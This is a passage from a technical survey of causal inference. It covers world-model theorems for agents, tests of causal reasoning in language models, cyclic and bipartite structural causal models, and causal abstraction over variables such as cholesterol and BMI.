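Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the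 best possible for every such goal, then its behaviour determines an estimate P̂ of each probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.007 when n = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it keeps up this relative success rate on long enough goals.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. We offer it a choice of two goals: the door must open at most r times in ten pushes, or more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. The best choice is "more than r" when r is 6 or less, and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. From this switch alone, we can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

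In simulations with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models of the environment even from agents that failed completely at some goals. An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need such a model, because it only has to identify the best action.

This model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment. An agent that knows what the button does can achieve any goal without knowing whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the reverse. It needs to know this only if somebody might unplug one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

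Later work weakened the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average. Nayebi treats each goal as a bet between two outcomes. A wrong bet adds more regret when the odds are clearer, so an agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the odds are clear. Nayebi also proved that this kind of behaviour, even from a perfect agent, does not in general determine counterfactuals, just as trial results do not.

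### Whether to build the graph in

Supporters of SCMs can cite the 2024 theorem, which shows that a robust agent needs the knowledge in a causal graph and its probabilities. Schölkopf and others had argued that causal representations would help machines generalise, and the theorem shows that the strongest kind of robustness requires them.

But the theorems show only that someone who could query the agent about enough shifts or goals could reconstruct the model from its answers. They do not show that a designer has to supply the graph or that the network has to store one. Richens and colleagues stress that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. If broad training produces robust agents without a built-in graph, adding one is unnecessary, and a wrong graph may do harm, as it did in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues.

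Building in causal structure could still save data or make an agent easier to check. Richens and colleagues think their theorem favours designs with an explicit world model, since the agent has to learn one anyway. Such a model predicts the results of actions, but it does not need to be a DAG.

### Language models and known causal facts

The early debate about language models was largely about whether they reason about causes or repeat what they have read. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It was right for 97% of the pairs in a standard collection, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. But the earlier methods solved a different problem, because they used only the variables' measured values and not their names. GPT-4 had also memorised part of the collection.

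Moritz Willig, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and later called them "causal parrots". Training texts contain sentences such as "altitude affects temperature", so a model that learns which words go together can produce a correct causal statement without being able to infer a new one.

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues designed two tests that are harder to answer from memory. One of them, CLadder, has about 10,000 yes/no questions covering all three levels of the causal hierarchy. Each item describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and ends with a question, such as whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, or 70% with a prompt that guided it through the steps of causal inference. Guessing would give about 50%. Replacing the nouns with nonsense words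 made little difference to its accuracy.

In the other test, Corr2Cause, a model is told which variables are correlated or independent and must judge whether a causal claim follows. The PC algorithm solves this kind of problem. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed claims and false alarms. A smaller model trained on such questions scored 95, but only 55 when the researchers reworded them, apparently because it had learned the wording more than the inference.

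### Results for models of 2026

CLadder scores have since risen sharply. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used its question generator to produce 9,866 new questions, and found that current reasoning models often answer more than 90% correctly. They also found that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning:

- In questions about average treatment effects, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, even if the question contains seven.
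- A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using superficial features of the text.
- Deleting the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.
- Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar wording.

Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data, but they cannot check this because the companies do not publish the data. The models may instead work out the shortcut themselves. In either case, a test that models can pass without the graph does not measure whether they can use one.

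CLadder also provides all the information needed to answer its questions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not test whether a model can judge if the evidence justifies any causal conclusion.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, include that judgement. Their program draws a new SCM for each problem, generates data from it and has a language model write a matching story. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, but the permeability of the soil, which nobody has recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. The system under test can write and run code, and should decline to answer if the story's graph does not identify the effect. These are some results from an exam of 100 tasks, averaged over three runs:

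| Model | Pass-or-fail tasks passed | Median error on numerical tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.223 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.080 |

The first column includes the cases where a model should have declined to answer. The errors are relative to the scale of each task. GPT-6 Astra passed 32 of the 34 fixed pass-or-fail tasks in all three runs. This is strong evidence that the best models can apply causal inference to new problems, since nobody had published the answers. But the story gives the model the causal relationships, so the exam does not test whether the model could have found the graph itself.

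Open-ended counterfactuals seem to be harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to trace the long-term consequences of an imagined change. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, at 64.62 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap with images. Models identified causal relations in a picture fairly reliably, but predicted what would follow from them less reliably. Both studies tested models older than GPT-6 Astra.

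### Networks that estimate effects from a table

Like the pretrained models that output graphs, a *prior-fitted network* learns causal inference from simulated problems, but it estimates the effect of a treatment directly. For each random SCM, the simulator generates a table of observational data, then intervenes on the treatment and records the outcomes. The network learns to predict these outcomes from the table.

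The user then gives the trained network a real table and gets an estimate at once, without drawing a graph or choosing variables to adjust for. With enough training, the prediction approaches an average over all the simulated models M, weighted by how probable the table makes them:

P(y | do(x), table) = Σ_M P(M | table) · P(y | do(x), M)

The weights depend partly on how often the simulator produces each model. For example, the earlier coin models Y := X and Y := U fit the same data, but the probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 1 and 0.5, respectively. If the simulator draws both equally often, the network should output 0.75, which is wrong for both models, and a longer table will not change this. The network can report a range of possible effects, but the probability of each one depends only on how often the simulator draws the models that produce it.

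Two networks from 2025 were trained under different assumptions about hidden confounding. Jake Robertson and colleagues trained Do-PFN on many kinds of graph, including some with hidden common causes. Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues trained CausalPFN on simulations that satisfy ignorability, which rules out hidden confounding. Yuchen Ma and colleagues then proposed CausalFM, which uses separate families of simulations for backdoor adjustment, frontdoor adjustment and instruments. The user therefore still has to decide which situation applies.

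Like the models that output graphs, these networks can give wrong answers with high confidence if the simulations don't cover the true process. Suppose we train a network only on simulations without hidden confounding, then give it the kidney-stone data without the stone-size column. It should estimate success rates near the raw 78% for open surgery and 83% for the puncture method, and so recommend the worse treatment. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, it would give this answer with higher confidence.

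Users of these networks do not need to supply a graph. However, an SCM generates every training example, so the networks are not evidence that causal inference is possible without SCMs.

### Telling a causal model from a store of causal statements

A system that has a causal model and one that remembers many causal statements will both answer questions about smoking and cancer correctly, but questions about a newly invented set of variables can distinguish them. Suppose there are 20 variables with two values each, and none has more than three direct causes. An experimenter can set each variable to either value or leave it alone, which allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different interventions. A causal model needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities to predict the results of all of them. No learner could have memorised all these results, so one that correctly predicts a random sample of them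 must be calculating them from something more compact.

A test of whether a learner can acquire a causal model has to withhold the graph and let the learner experiment, because success with a supplied graph shows only that the learner can use a causal model.

Another good test is to change a single mechanism. If somebody takes the battery out of a smoke alarm, a learner with a causal model should change its prediction about whether the alarm will sound, but not about how fast the fire will spread. A learner that relies on remembered statements may still predict that smoke will set off the alarm, or may change predictions that have nothing to do with the battery. The test should also include questions that leave out necessary information, to check whether the learner notices.

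CausalDS uses new systems and includes unanswerable questions, but its stories supply the causal graph. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had to discover the graph by experiment, though it had at most ten variables.

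## Whether graphs can represent feedback, time and equilibrium

Many real systems contain feedback, which a DAG cannot show directly. A cold room makes a thermostat open the radiator valve, and the open valve warms the room. In a market, the price affects how much people buy and sell, and these quantities affect the price. Researchers have extended causal graphs to such systems in several ways, each of which needs extra data or assumptions.

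### Unrolling a loop in time

The simplest repair is to remove the cycles by giving every variable a separate node for each moment, as with the dominoes and billiard balls. Let

Xₜ := 0.5 Yₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

Yₜ := 0.5 Xₜ₋₁ + Vₜ

where U and V are independent noise with new values at every step. An intervention now has to specify how long it lasts. Raising X by 1 for a single step raises Y by 0.5 one step later and X by 0.25 the step after that, and the effect then dies away. Keeping X higher by 1 permanently keeps Y higher by 0.5.

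*Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (Kraus, 2026) uses an unrolled graph for materials that deteriorate under load. Damage can make a material relax faster, and relaxation changes how much further damage occurs. The model allows such feedback as long as every loop includes a delay of at least one step. But when part of a plate weakens, the forces across the whole plate shift at once, which changes the strain and therefore the damage within the same step. The strain is measured, so Kraus can treat it as given when learning the graph. To predict the effect of an intervention, however, the program has to solve this loop as simultaneous equations.

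Unrolling also requires measurements at least as fast as the feedback. Suppose we record X and Y only at every second step. Substituting one equation into the other gives

Xₜ = 0.25 Xₜ₋₂ + Uₜ + 0.5 Vₜ₋₁

Yₜ = 0.25 Yₜ₋₂ + Vₜ + 0.5 Uₜ₋₁

Although X and Y drive each other, their recorded values share no noise terms. The two series are therefore independent, and no discovery method could find the connection from these data.

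Slow measurement can also create false connections. Let Xₜ := 0.5 Xₜ₋₁ + Uₜ and Yₜ := Xₜ₋₁ + Vₜ, and again record only every second step. The skipped value Xₜ₋₁ is then a hidden common cause of Xₜ and Yₜ, which remain correlated even after we account for the previous recorded values.

Many systems change continuously and have no natural time step. Stochastic differential equations describe them by giving the rate at which each variable changes, plus continuous noise. An arrow X → M then means that X appears in the equation for M's rate of change. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, study chains such as

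dX = −X dt + dW₁

dM = (X − M) dt + dW₂

dY = (M − Y) dt + dW₃

where the W terms are independent noise. X affects Y only through M. But if we take readings at intervals of length h, the model that fits them has a direct arrow from X to Y, because X has time to affect M, and M to affect Y, between readings. The coefficient on this arrow is h/2 times the one on X → M. With h = 0.1 it is only 5% as large, but with h = 2 the two are equal.

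Sokol and Hansen avoided choosing a time step by defining interventions on the differential equations themselves. In Boeken and Mooij's dynamic SCMs, one node represents the whole history of a variable, such as the temperature of a room over a day. This keeps the graph small, but cycles can return because the day's temperatures and valve settings affect each other.

### Allowing cycles

We can also leave time out and allow the graph to contain cycles. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, set out a general theory of such models. Take the loop

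X = aY + U

Y = bX + V

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

X = (U + aV)/(1 − ab)

Y = (V + bU)/(1 − ab)

The solution is unique unless ab = 1. For a = b = 0.5 and U = V = 1, both variables equal 2. Interventions work as they do in an acyclic SCM, so under do(X = 0), Y falls to 1.

These equations describe where the unrolled loop settles if U and V stay constant. A lasting rise of 1 in U first raises X by 1. Further passes round the loop add ab, then (ab)², and so on, so X rises by 1/(1 − ab) in total, or 4/3 in this example.

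If the noise changes faster than the loop can settle, the cyclic model gives the wrong distribution. With a = b = 0.5 and equal noise variances, the cyclic model gives a correlation of 0.8 between X and Y, but in the unrolled model, where the noise changes at every step, their correlation at any one moment is zero.

Even if the solution is unique, the system may not reach it. For a = b = 2 and U = V = 1 the solution is X = Y = −1, but an unrolled loop that starts from zero gives 1, 3, 7 and keeps growing without limit. The loop settles only if ab lies between −1 and 1. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives a general method for turning a common type of time-series model into an SCM of its equilibrium, but the method also requires stability.

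If ab = 1, the equations may have no solution. With a = b = 1 they contradict each other unless V = −U, in which case infinitely many solutions exist. Bongers and colleagues show that cyclic SCMs in general can lose most of what makes acyclic ones convenient:

- The model may define no probability distribution, or more than one.
- An intervention may turn a model that has a solution into one that has none.
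- We may be unable to drop a variable and still have an SCM for the rest. If we can, the new graph may contain arrows that the old one does not explain.
- Setting one variable may change another even though no path of arrows leads from the first to the second.
- Variables that the graph d-separates may be dependent.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how an intervention can destroy a solution. Let A = B + C + U, B = A + V and C = W − B. Since B + C = W, the unique solution has A = W + U. If we set C to 1, the other equations become A = B + 1 + U and B = A + V, which contradict each other unless U + V = −1. Before the intervention, C cancelled B's effect on A. Setting C to 1 leaves the loop between A and B, whose coefficients have product ab = 1.

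*Simple* SCMs exclude such cases. In a simple SCM, every subset of the equations has a unique solution for its own variables, whatever values the other variables take. All acyclic SCMs are simple, and so is the loop between X and Y unless ab = 1. The example with A, B and C isn't simple, because A and B have no unique solution once we fix C.

In a simple SCM, every intervention and counterfactual has a well-defined answer, we can drop any variable, and the arrows have their usual causal meaning. d-separation is the only property on the list that is not fully restored. Simplicity guarantees that the equations have a solution, but not that the system settles into it. For example, the loop with a = b = 2 is simple but never settles.

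### From d-separation to σ-separation

Bongers and colleagues use this example to show how d-separation can fail. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, and let

X₃ = X₁X₄ + N₃

X₄ = X₂X₃ + N₄

The graph is X₁ → X₃ ⇄ X₄ ← X₂. By the usual rule, X₃ and X₄ together d-separate X₁ from X₂, since each path has a chain with one of them in the middle. But the joint density, writing p₃ and p₄ for the densities of the two noise terms, is

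p(x₁) · p(x₂) · p₃(x₃ − x₁x₄) · p₄(x₄ − x₂x₃) · |1 − x₁x₂|

The last factor comes from solving the loop. We cannot split it into one part for x₁ and another for x₂, so X₁ and X₂ are dependent given X₃ and X₄. In a linear model this factor is a constant, such as |1 − ab|, so d-separation still works for linear loops with suitable noise. It also works for discrete variables, under a further condition on solutions.

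For other loops, *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Forré and Mooij, 2017) introduced σ-separation, which changes one part of the blocking rule. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork now blocks a path only if the path has an arrow from that variable to a variable outside its feedback loop. In the example, the arrow X₃ → X₄ stays inside the loop, so conditioning on X₃ does not block the path, and σ-separation correctly implies no independence. In an acyclic graph, the two rules are the same.

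We can get the same result by replacing the loop with its solution. X₃ and X₄ then each have arrows from both X₁ and X₂, and ordinary d-separation applies to the new graph.

A cyclic graph implies fewer independences than an acyclic one, so data can rule out fewer graphs. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) extends the do-calculus to cyclic models, and *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (2018) extends causal discovery from independence tests to them.

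### A bathtub with three ways to set the depth

Even a simple SCM gives each variable its own equation, and do(X = x) replaces that equation. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, argues that some systems at equilibrium do not fit this pattern. The example, which goes back to Iwasaki and Simon, is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Once the water level is steady,

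1. outflow = inflow
2. outflow = K · √pressure
3. pressure = g · depth

where K is the area of the drain and g the strength of gravity. With an inflow of 2, K = 1 and g = 10, the outflow is 2, the pressure at the drain is 4 and the depth is 0.4.

Now suppose that somebody forces the depth to be 0.5. The equation "depth = 0.5" has to replace one of the three, and each choice corresponds to a different physical procedure:

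| Equation replaced | Procedure | Outflow | Pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cut the tub's wall at a height of 0.5 and add enough water to keep it overflowing | 2.24 | 5 |
| 2 | Block the drain and, once the water is 0.5 deep, send the inflow straight to the outlet | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | Seal the tub with a lid at a height of 0.5 and keep it completely full | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, outflow means the flow through the drain and excludes the water that spills over the side. The depth is the same in all three cases, but the outflow and pressure differ, so the intervention do(depth = 0.5) has no single meaning.

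The obvious SCM for this tub solves the third equation for depth, so it treats every intervention on depth like the lid and gives the wrong answer for a tub that overflows. A model of the tub over time may give a different answer. If depth changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, and pressure and outflow adjust instantly, then the equation for depth becomes "outflow = inflow" at equilibrium. Fixing the depth in this dynamic model gives the first row of the table. As Desai and colleagues note, Dash warned in 2005 that letting a system settle and then intervening in the equilibrium model may give a different result from intervening in the dynamics.

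As with the shape of the carburettor, the modeller could add a variable for the procedure to the SCM, but would first have to work out its effects from the physics.

### Graphs of variables and equations

Mooij's solution is a bipartite graph, which has one kind of node for variables and another for equations. A line joins each variable to every equation in which it appears. An intervention is written with both the variable and the equation it replaces, so do(f₁: depth = 0.5) describes the overflowing tub and do(f₃: depth = 0.5) the sealed one. Tineke Blom, Mirthe van Diepen and Mooij proposed this notation in 2021. Mooij has since examined all nine combinations of one equation and one of the variables outflow, pressure and depth. Six have a unique solution, and each corresponds to a procedure someone could carry out on a real tub. The other three generally have no solution. For instance,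 replacing the second equation with "outflow = 3" contradicts the first, which still requires an outflow of 2.

The direction of causation comes from Simon's causal ordering algorithm of 1953, which finds the order in which the equations can be solved. The first equation has only one unknown, the outflow. Once we know the outflow, the second gives the pressure, and the third then gives the depth. The order is therefore

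inflow → outflow → pressure → depth

This correctly shows which variables respond to a lasting change from outside, though it may look backwards because the weight of the water causes the pressure. Halving the drain area raises the pressure from 4 to 16 and the depth from 0.4 to 1.6, while the outflow returns to 2. Moving the tub to Mars, where g is about 3.7, raises the depth to 1.08 and leaves the outflow and pressure as they were.

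An intervention can reverse this order. In the overflowing tub, depth determines pressure, which determines outflow. An intervention in an SCM only deletes arrows, so it cannot reverse them.

The order can also depend on operating conditions. Desai and colleagues consider controllers that keep adjusting until the error is zero. With such a thermostat, the setpoint determines the room's temperature, and the temperature and the weather together determine how far the valve opens. The long-run room temperature is therefore independent of the weather. But if it is so cold that the valve is fully open, the weather affects the room's temperature again.

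Some equations cannot be solved one at a time. Mooij's example is a market, for which we can use these invented equations:

supply = price + 2

demand = 10 − price

supply = demand

Each equation has two unknowns, so Simon's algorithm puts all three in one group to be solved together, which gives a price of 4 and a quantity of 6. Fixing the price at 5 is as ambiguous as fixing the depth of the water:

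- A legal minimum price replaces "supply = demand". Sellers offer 7 units and buyers want 5.
- A state monopoly that sells whatever buyers want at a price of 5 replaces the supply equation. The quantity is 5.
- A government that buys everything on offer at a price of 5 replaces the demand equation. The quantity is 7.

Mooij also defines a separation rule for bipartite graphs. Like σ-separation, it treats each group of simultaneous equations as a unit, and it also uses the fact that some variables completely determine others. For example, the inflow to the bathtub determines the outflow, so the outflow is independent of the depth given the inflow.

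Every SCM can be written as a bipartite model. Causal constraint models are more general still, and consist of constraints, each with a list of the interventions under which it holds. Mooij regards bipartite models as a compromise because they cover more systems than SCMs but still let us reason from a graph.

A bipartite model requires more knowledge than a DAG, because the modeller has to know which variables appear in each equation. Having that knowledge is realistic for bathtubs and electrical circuits, but much less so for a cell or a national economy. Nobody has yet developed algorithms that learn such models from data. Bipartite models also describe only the equilibrium, and they still assume modularity, which Cartwright disputes.

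### Loops that look like hidden common causes

Engineers often simplify a fast feedback loop by collapsing it into one node. Bongers and colleagues show that this is valid if the loop's equations have a unique solution, but Desai and colleagues point out that the collapsed graph leaves out the effects of noise inside the loop. They describe a power converter with separate meters for voltage and current. Control loops inside the converter disturb both readings, so the readings move together. An analyst who sees only the meters might look for an outside influence on both, when the cause is inside the converter. The collapsed graph therefore needs a two-headed arrow between the readings, the usual symbol for a hidden common cause.

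Desai and colleagues calculate how strong this correlation is for a loop of two variables:

dX₁ = (aX₂ − cX₁) dt + dW₁

dX₂ = (bX₁ − cX₂) dt + dW₂

Here c is the rate at which each variable returns to zero by itself, and the noise terms are independent with unit strength. If the loop is stable, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is

(a + b) / (4(c² − ab))

The covariance is zero if a = −b, so not every noisy loop makes its variables look confounded. But with a = −2, b = 1 and c = 1, the covariance is −0.083. In this case, holding X₁ one unit higher makes X₂ settle one unit higher, so the true effect is +1. A regression of X₂ on X₁ gives a coefficient of −0.125. The sign is wrong because the regression mixes the effect of X₁ on X₂ with the stronger, negative effect of X₂ on X₁.

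More data would not correct this error, but an experiment can. An engineer can add a slowly varying signal, unrelated to the noise, to X₁. This signal can serve as an instrument because it affects X₂ only through X₁. The instrumental estimate of the effect is 0.99.

The noise also shows why a unique equilibrium is not enough. As c falls from 1 to 0.01, the long-run response of X₂ to a constant push on X₁ rises only from 0.33 to 0.50, so the collapsed graph hardly changes. But the variance of X₁ grows from 0.67 to 75, because the loop recovers more slowly from each disturbance. At c = 0, the loop still has a unique equilibrium but never settles there.

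A system that relies on the collapsed loop also has to be slow enough relative to the loop. In a model of a vehicle convoy, Desai and colleagues could predict the speed of a supervisor's response to within 1% when the supervisor was five times slower than the vehicles' own controls. To predict the variance of the supervisor's random fluctuations to within 10%, they needed it to be about 76 times slower. In a model of a power converter, a ratio of 8 to 14 was enough. These results are for linear systems, or linear approximations, with noise that is uncorrelated over time. A strongly nonlinear loop could behave differently, especially near the point where it becomes unstable.

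### Which repair suits which system

| System | Suitable model | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback takes longer than the gap between measurements | Time-unrolled graph | A delay in every loop |
| Change is continuous | Stochastic differential equations or a dynamic SCM | Equations for the rates of change, or frequent readings |
| A loop settles before its surroundings change | Simple cyclic SCM | A stable equilibrium and a separate equation for each variable |
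| People can fix the same variable in different ways | Bipartite model | Knowledge of which variables appear in each equation |
| A fast, noisy loop sits inside a slower system | Collapsed loop with two-headed arrows | Stability and a large difference in speed |

Unrolling in time could in principle cover many of these systems, since Bongers and colleagues note that the processes behind such loops are acyclic over time. But this often requires data that researchers do not have. The other models are useful when researchers cannot measure the process fast enough, or when only the long-run result matters.

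Experiments can help researchers choose between the models. If measuring twice as often changes the estimated arrows, the original interval was probably too long for an unrolled graph. To check whether an equilibrium model is suitable, researchers can disturb the system and see whether it settles again before the next disturbance.

The bathtub example suggests that we can test whether do(X = x) is precise enough by fixing X at the same value in two different ways. If the other variables settle at different values, the model must specify what each method changes. Passive observation cannot replace this test, because an undisturbed bathtub satisfies the same three equations no matter which one an intervention later replaces.

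## Whether the variables in a graph can be well defined

An SCM takes its variables as given, but we can describe most complex systems at several scales. A doctor can record one figure for a patient's cholesterol or several, and an economist can model single purchases or a country's total spending. This choice can make do(X = x) ambiguous, as it was for the depth of the bathtub. The ambiguity there came from the physics that connects the variables, but it can also come from how people have defined a variable.

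### Total cholesterol and body mass index

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes conflicting experiments on total cholesterol. In some, diets that raised total cholesterol increased heart disease, and in others, such diets reduced it. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, and different diets raise different ones. According to the consensus the paper cites, low-density lipoprotein cholesterol (LDL) is harmful and high-density lipoprotein cholesterol (HDL) is protective.

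Suppose that the risk of heart disease, on an invented scale, is 2 × LDL − HDL:

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 170 | 50 | 220 | 290 |
| 150 | 70 | 220 | 230 |

The first two rows have the same total and very different risks, so setting the total to 200 has no single effect. Raising the total has no single effect either. Starting from the first row, 20 more units of LDL raise the risk by 40, while 20 more units of HDL lower it by 20.

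*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) treats the sum as a constraint that always holds. Setting the total to a new value then contradicts the equations for its parts, unless the modeller disconnects one part from its equation. The result is unique once the modeller has chosen which part to disconnect. An intervention on the total must therefore also specify that part, much as an intervention in Mooij's bathtub example must specify which equation it replaces.

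The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised the same problem for body mass index (BMI), weight divided by height squared. People can lower their BMI by eating less, exercising or taking up smoking, and these have different effects on their health. On this view, researchers should ask about the effects of particular actions instead of the effect of BMI.

One reply is that the effect of BMI is an average over the ways people change it. In the cholesterol example, if half of the people whose total rises by 20 gain LDL and half gain HDL, their risk rises by 10 on average. But this figure is wrong for any population with a different mix. Pearl replies, as he does for smoking, that obesity can have effects even if nobody can set it directly. That is reasonable if BMI itself affects health. But if fat and muscle affect health differently, the model needs separate variables for them,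 whether or not anybody can set them.

Definitions can also tie variables to each other. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, consider the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise means an hour less of something else. The health effect of more exercise therefore can't be separated from the effect of less sleep, work or other activity.

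### Starting from the available actions

A common definition of an intervention on X is an action that affects the other variables only through X. To check this, we need to know what X causes, so the definition is circular for anyone who wants to define causes by means of interventions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia start instead from a set of *elementary actions*, the simple things that somebody can do to the system. Relative to this set, X causes Y if the set contains only actions of these two kinds:

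- actions that change P(X) and preserve P(Y | X)
- actions that preserve P(X) and change P(Y | X)

The principle of independent causal mechanisms thus becomes the definition of causal direction.

One of their examples is a hutch of rabbits, where X is the total amount of food eaten in a day and Y is the amount per rabbit. If there is plenty of food, adding rabbits raises the total but not the amount per rabbit, and an appetiser raises both, so Y causes X. If food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total, and putting out more food raises both, so X causes Y.

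The causal direction can also differ between a single event and a daily total. At a cigarette machine, customers insert money before a packet comes out, so in each sale the money causes the packet to come out. For daily totals, the number of packets sold causes the takings, because persuading some smokers not to buy reduces both, while a very small price rise changes only the takings.

The direction of causation between two averages can depend on which of the underlying variables are changed. Suppose that X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, and each effect is an exact copy of its cause. Let X̄ be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Ȳ the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Somebody who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will find that X̄ affects Ȳ and not the reverse, while somebody who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite. Both are right about the effects of their own actions, so the system alone does not determine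 the direction of the arrow between the averages.

This account explains how competent people can disagree about a causal direction, but it doesn't settle which actions are elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that their choices rest on what seems natural to them and that some cases have no clear answer. For example, a marketing campaign that raises sales and revenue by the same factor could count as an intervention on either.

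### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

Causal abstraction makes the relation between two levels of description precise. Let τ be a function that maps each state of a detailed model to a state of a coarse one, for example by adding LDL and HDL. We can predict the coarse result of an intervention by intervening in the detailed model and then applying τ, or by translating the intervention into coarse terms and carrying it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same result.

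Rubenstein and colleagues call this an *exact transformation*. It requires a function ω that translates interventions, such that for every allowed intervention i on the detailed model

τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i))

The left-hand side is the distribution we get by applying τ to the detailed variables. There are two further conditions:

- Every coarse intervention corresponds to at least one detailed intervention, so that somebody could in principle carry it out.
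- If one detailed intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation also extends the other's translation.

To see why the condition on extensions matters, suppose that X₁ is always 1 and the coarse variable is X₁ + X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 fixes the sum at 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well fixes it at 0. The second intervention only extends the first in the detailed model, but it contradicts the first in the coarse model.

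Total cholesterol fails the main condition. Setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 gives a risk of 250, while setting both to 100 gives a risk of 100. Both interventions translate to do(total = 200) in the coarse model, which gives only one risk for that intervention.

Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller choose ω, which leaves a loophole. We could translate one intervention as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 250" and the other as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 100". The equation would then hold, but the coarse model would no longer predict the risk. Beckers and Joseph Halpern closed this loophole in 2019 by deriving ω from τ. Under their rule, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) restate it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the states that a detailed intervention allows must map onto exactly the states that its translation allows. An intervention on LDL and HDL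 does not fix the risk, so its translation cannot fix it either.

Beckers and Halpern also defined a stricter notion, *constructive abstraction*. It requires each coarse variable to depend on its own non-overlapping group of detailed variables, and the coarse model to give the correct result for every possible coarse intervention.

Some totals are well defined because their effects do not depend on how they are divided. Suppose a firm advertises in two regions, and each pound it spends in one region adds £2 to sales there and £1 to sales in the other. Spending £100 in the north and £50 in the south produces sales of £250 and £200, while spending £75 in each produces £225 and £225. Total sales are £450 both times, because every pound adds £3 wherever the firm spends it. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for averages in linear models. The result also depends on which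 interventions the model allows. In this example, each intervention must set spending in both regions, sales in both regions, or all four variables. Fixing sales in the north alone does not correspond to any intervention on the totals, since it does not fix total sales.

Even total cholesterol can be a well-defined variable if the interventions are restricted. If everybody has an HDL of 50 and the only available action is a drug that changes LDL, then the risk is always 2 × total − 150. Total cholesterol would no longer be well defined if a drug that changes HDL became available.

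### Approximations and clusters

Few real systems will meet these conditions exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested relaxing them, since a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be more useful than an accurate one with many. Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern developed a theory of such approximate abstractions in 2019.

The size of the error depends on which interventions are available. At a total cholesterol of 200, the risk is 400 − 3 × HDL. If every available diet keeps HDL between 40 and 60, the risk lies between 220 and 280, and a prediction of 250 is wrong by at most 30. If HDL can take any value from 0 to 200, even the best single prediction can be wrong by 300.

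Another way to simplify a graph is to group variables without adding them up. A node for the cluster {LDL, HDL} takes pairs of numbers as values, so setting it to (150, 50) is unambiguous. A graph over clusters has an arrow from one cluster to another if some variable in the first directly causes some variable in the second. The researcher does not have to know how the variables within a cluster affect each other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) requires only that the clustering create no cycles. In the chain A → B → C, for example, A and C cannot form a cluster without B, because that cluster would be both a cause and an effect of B.

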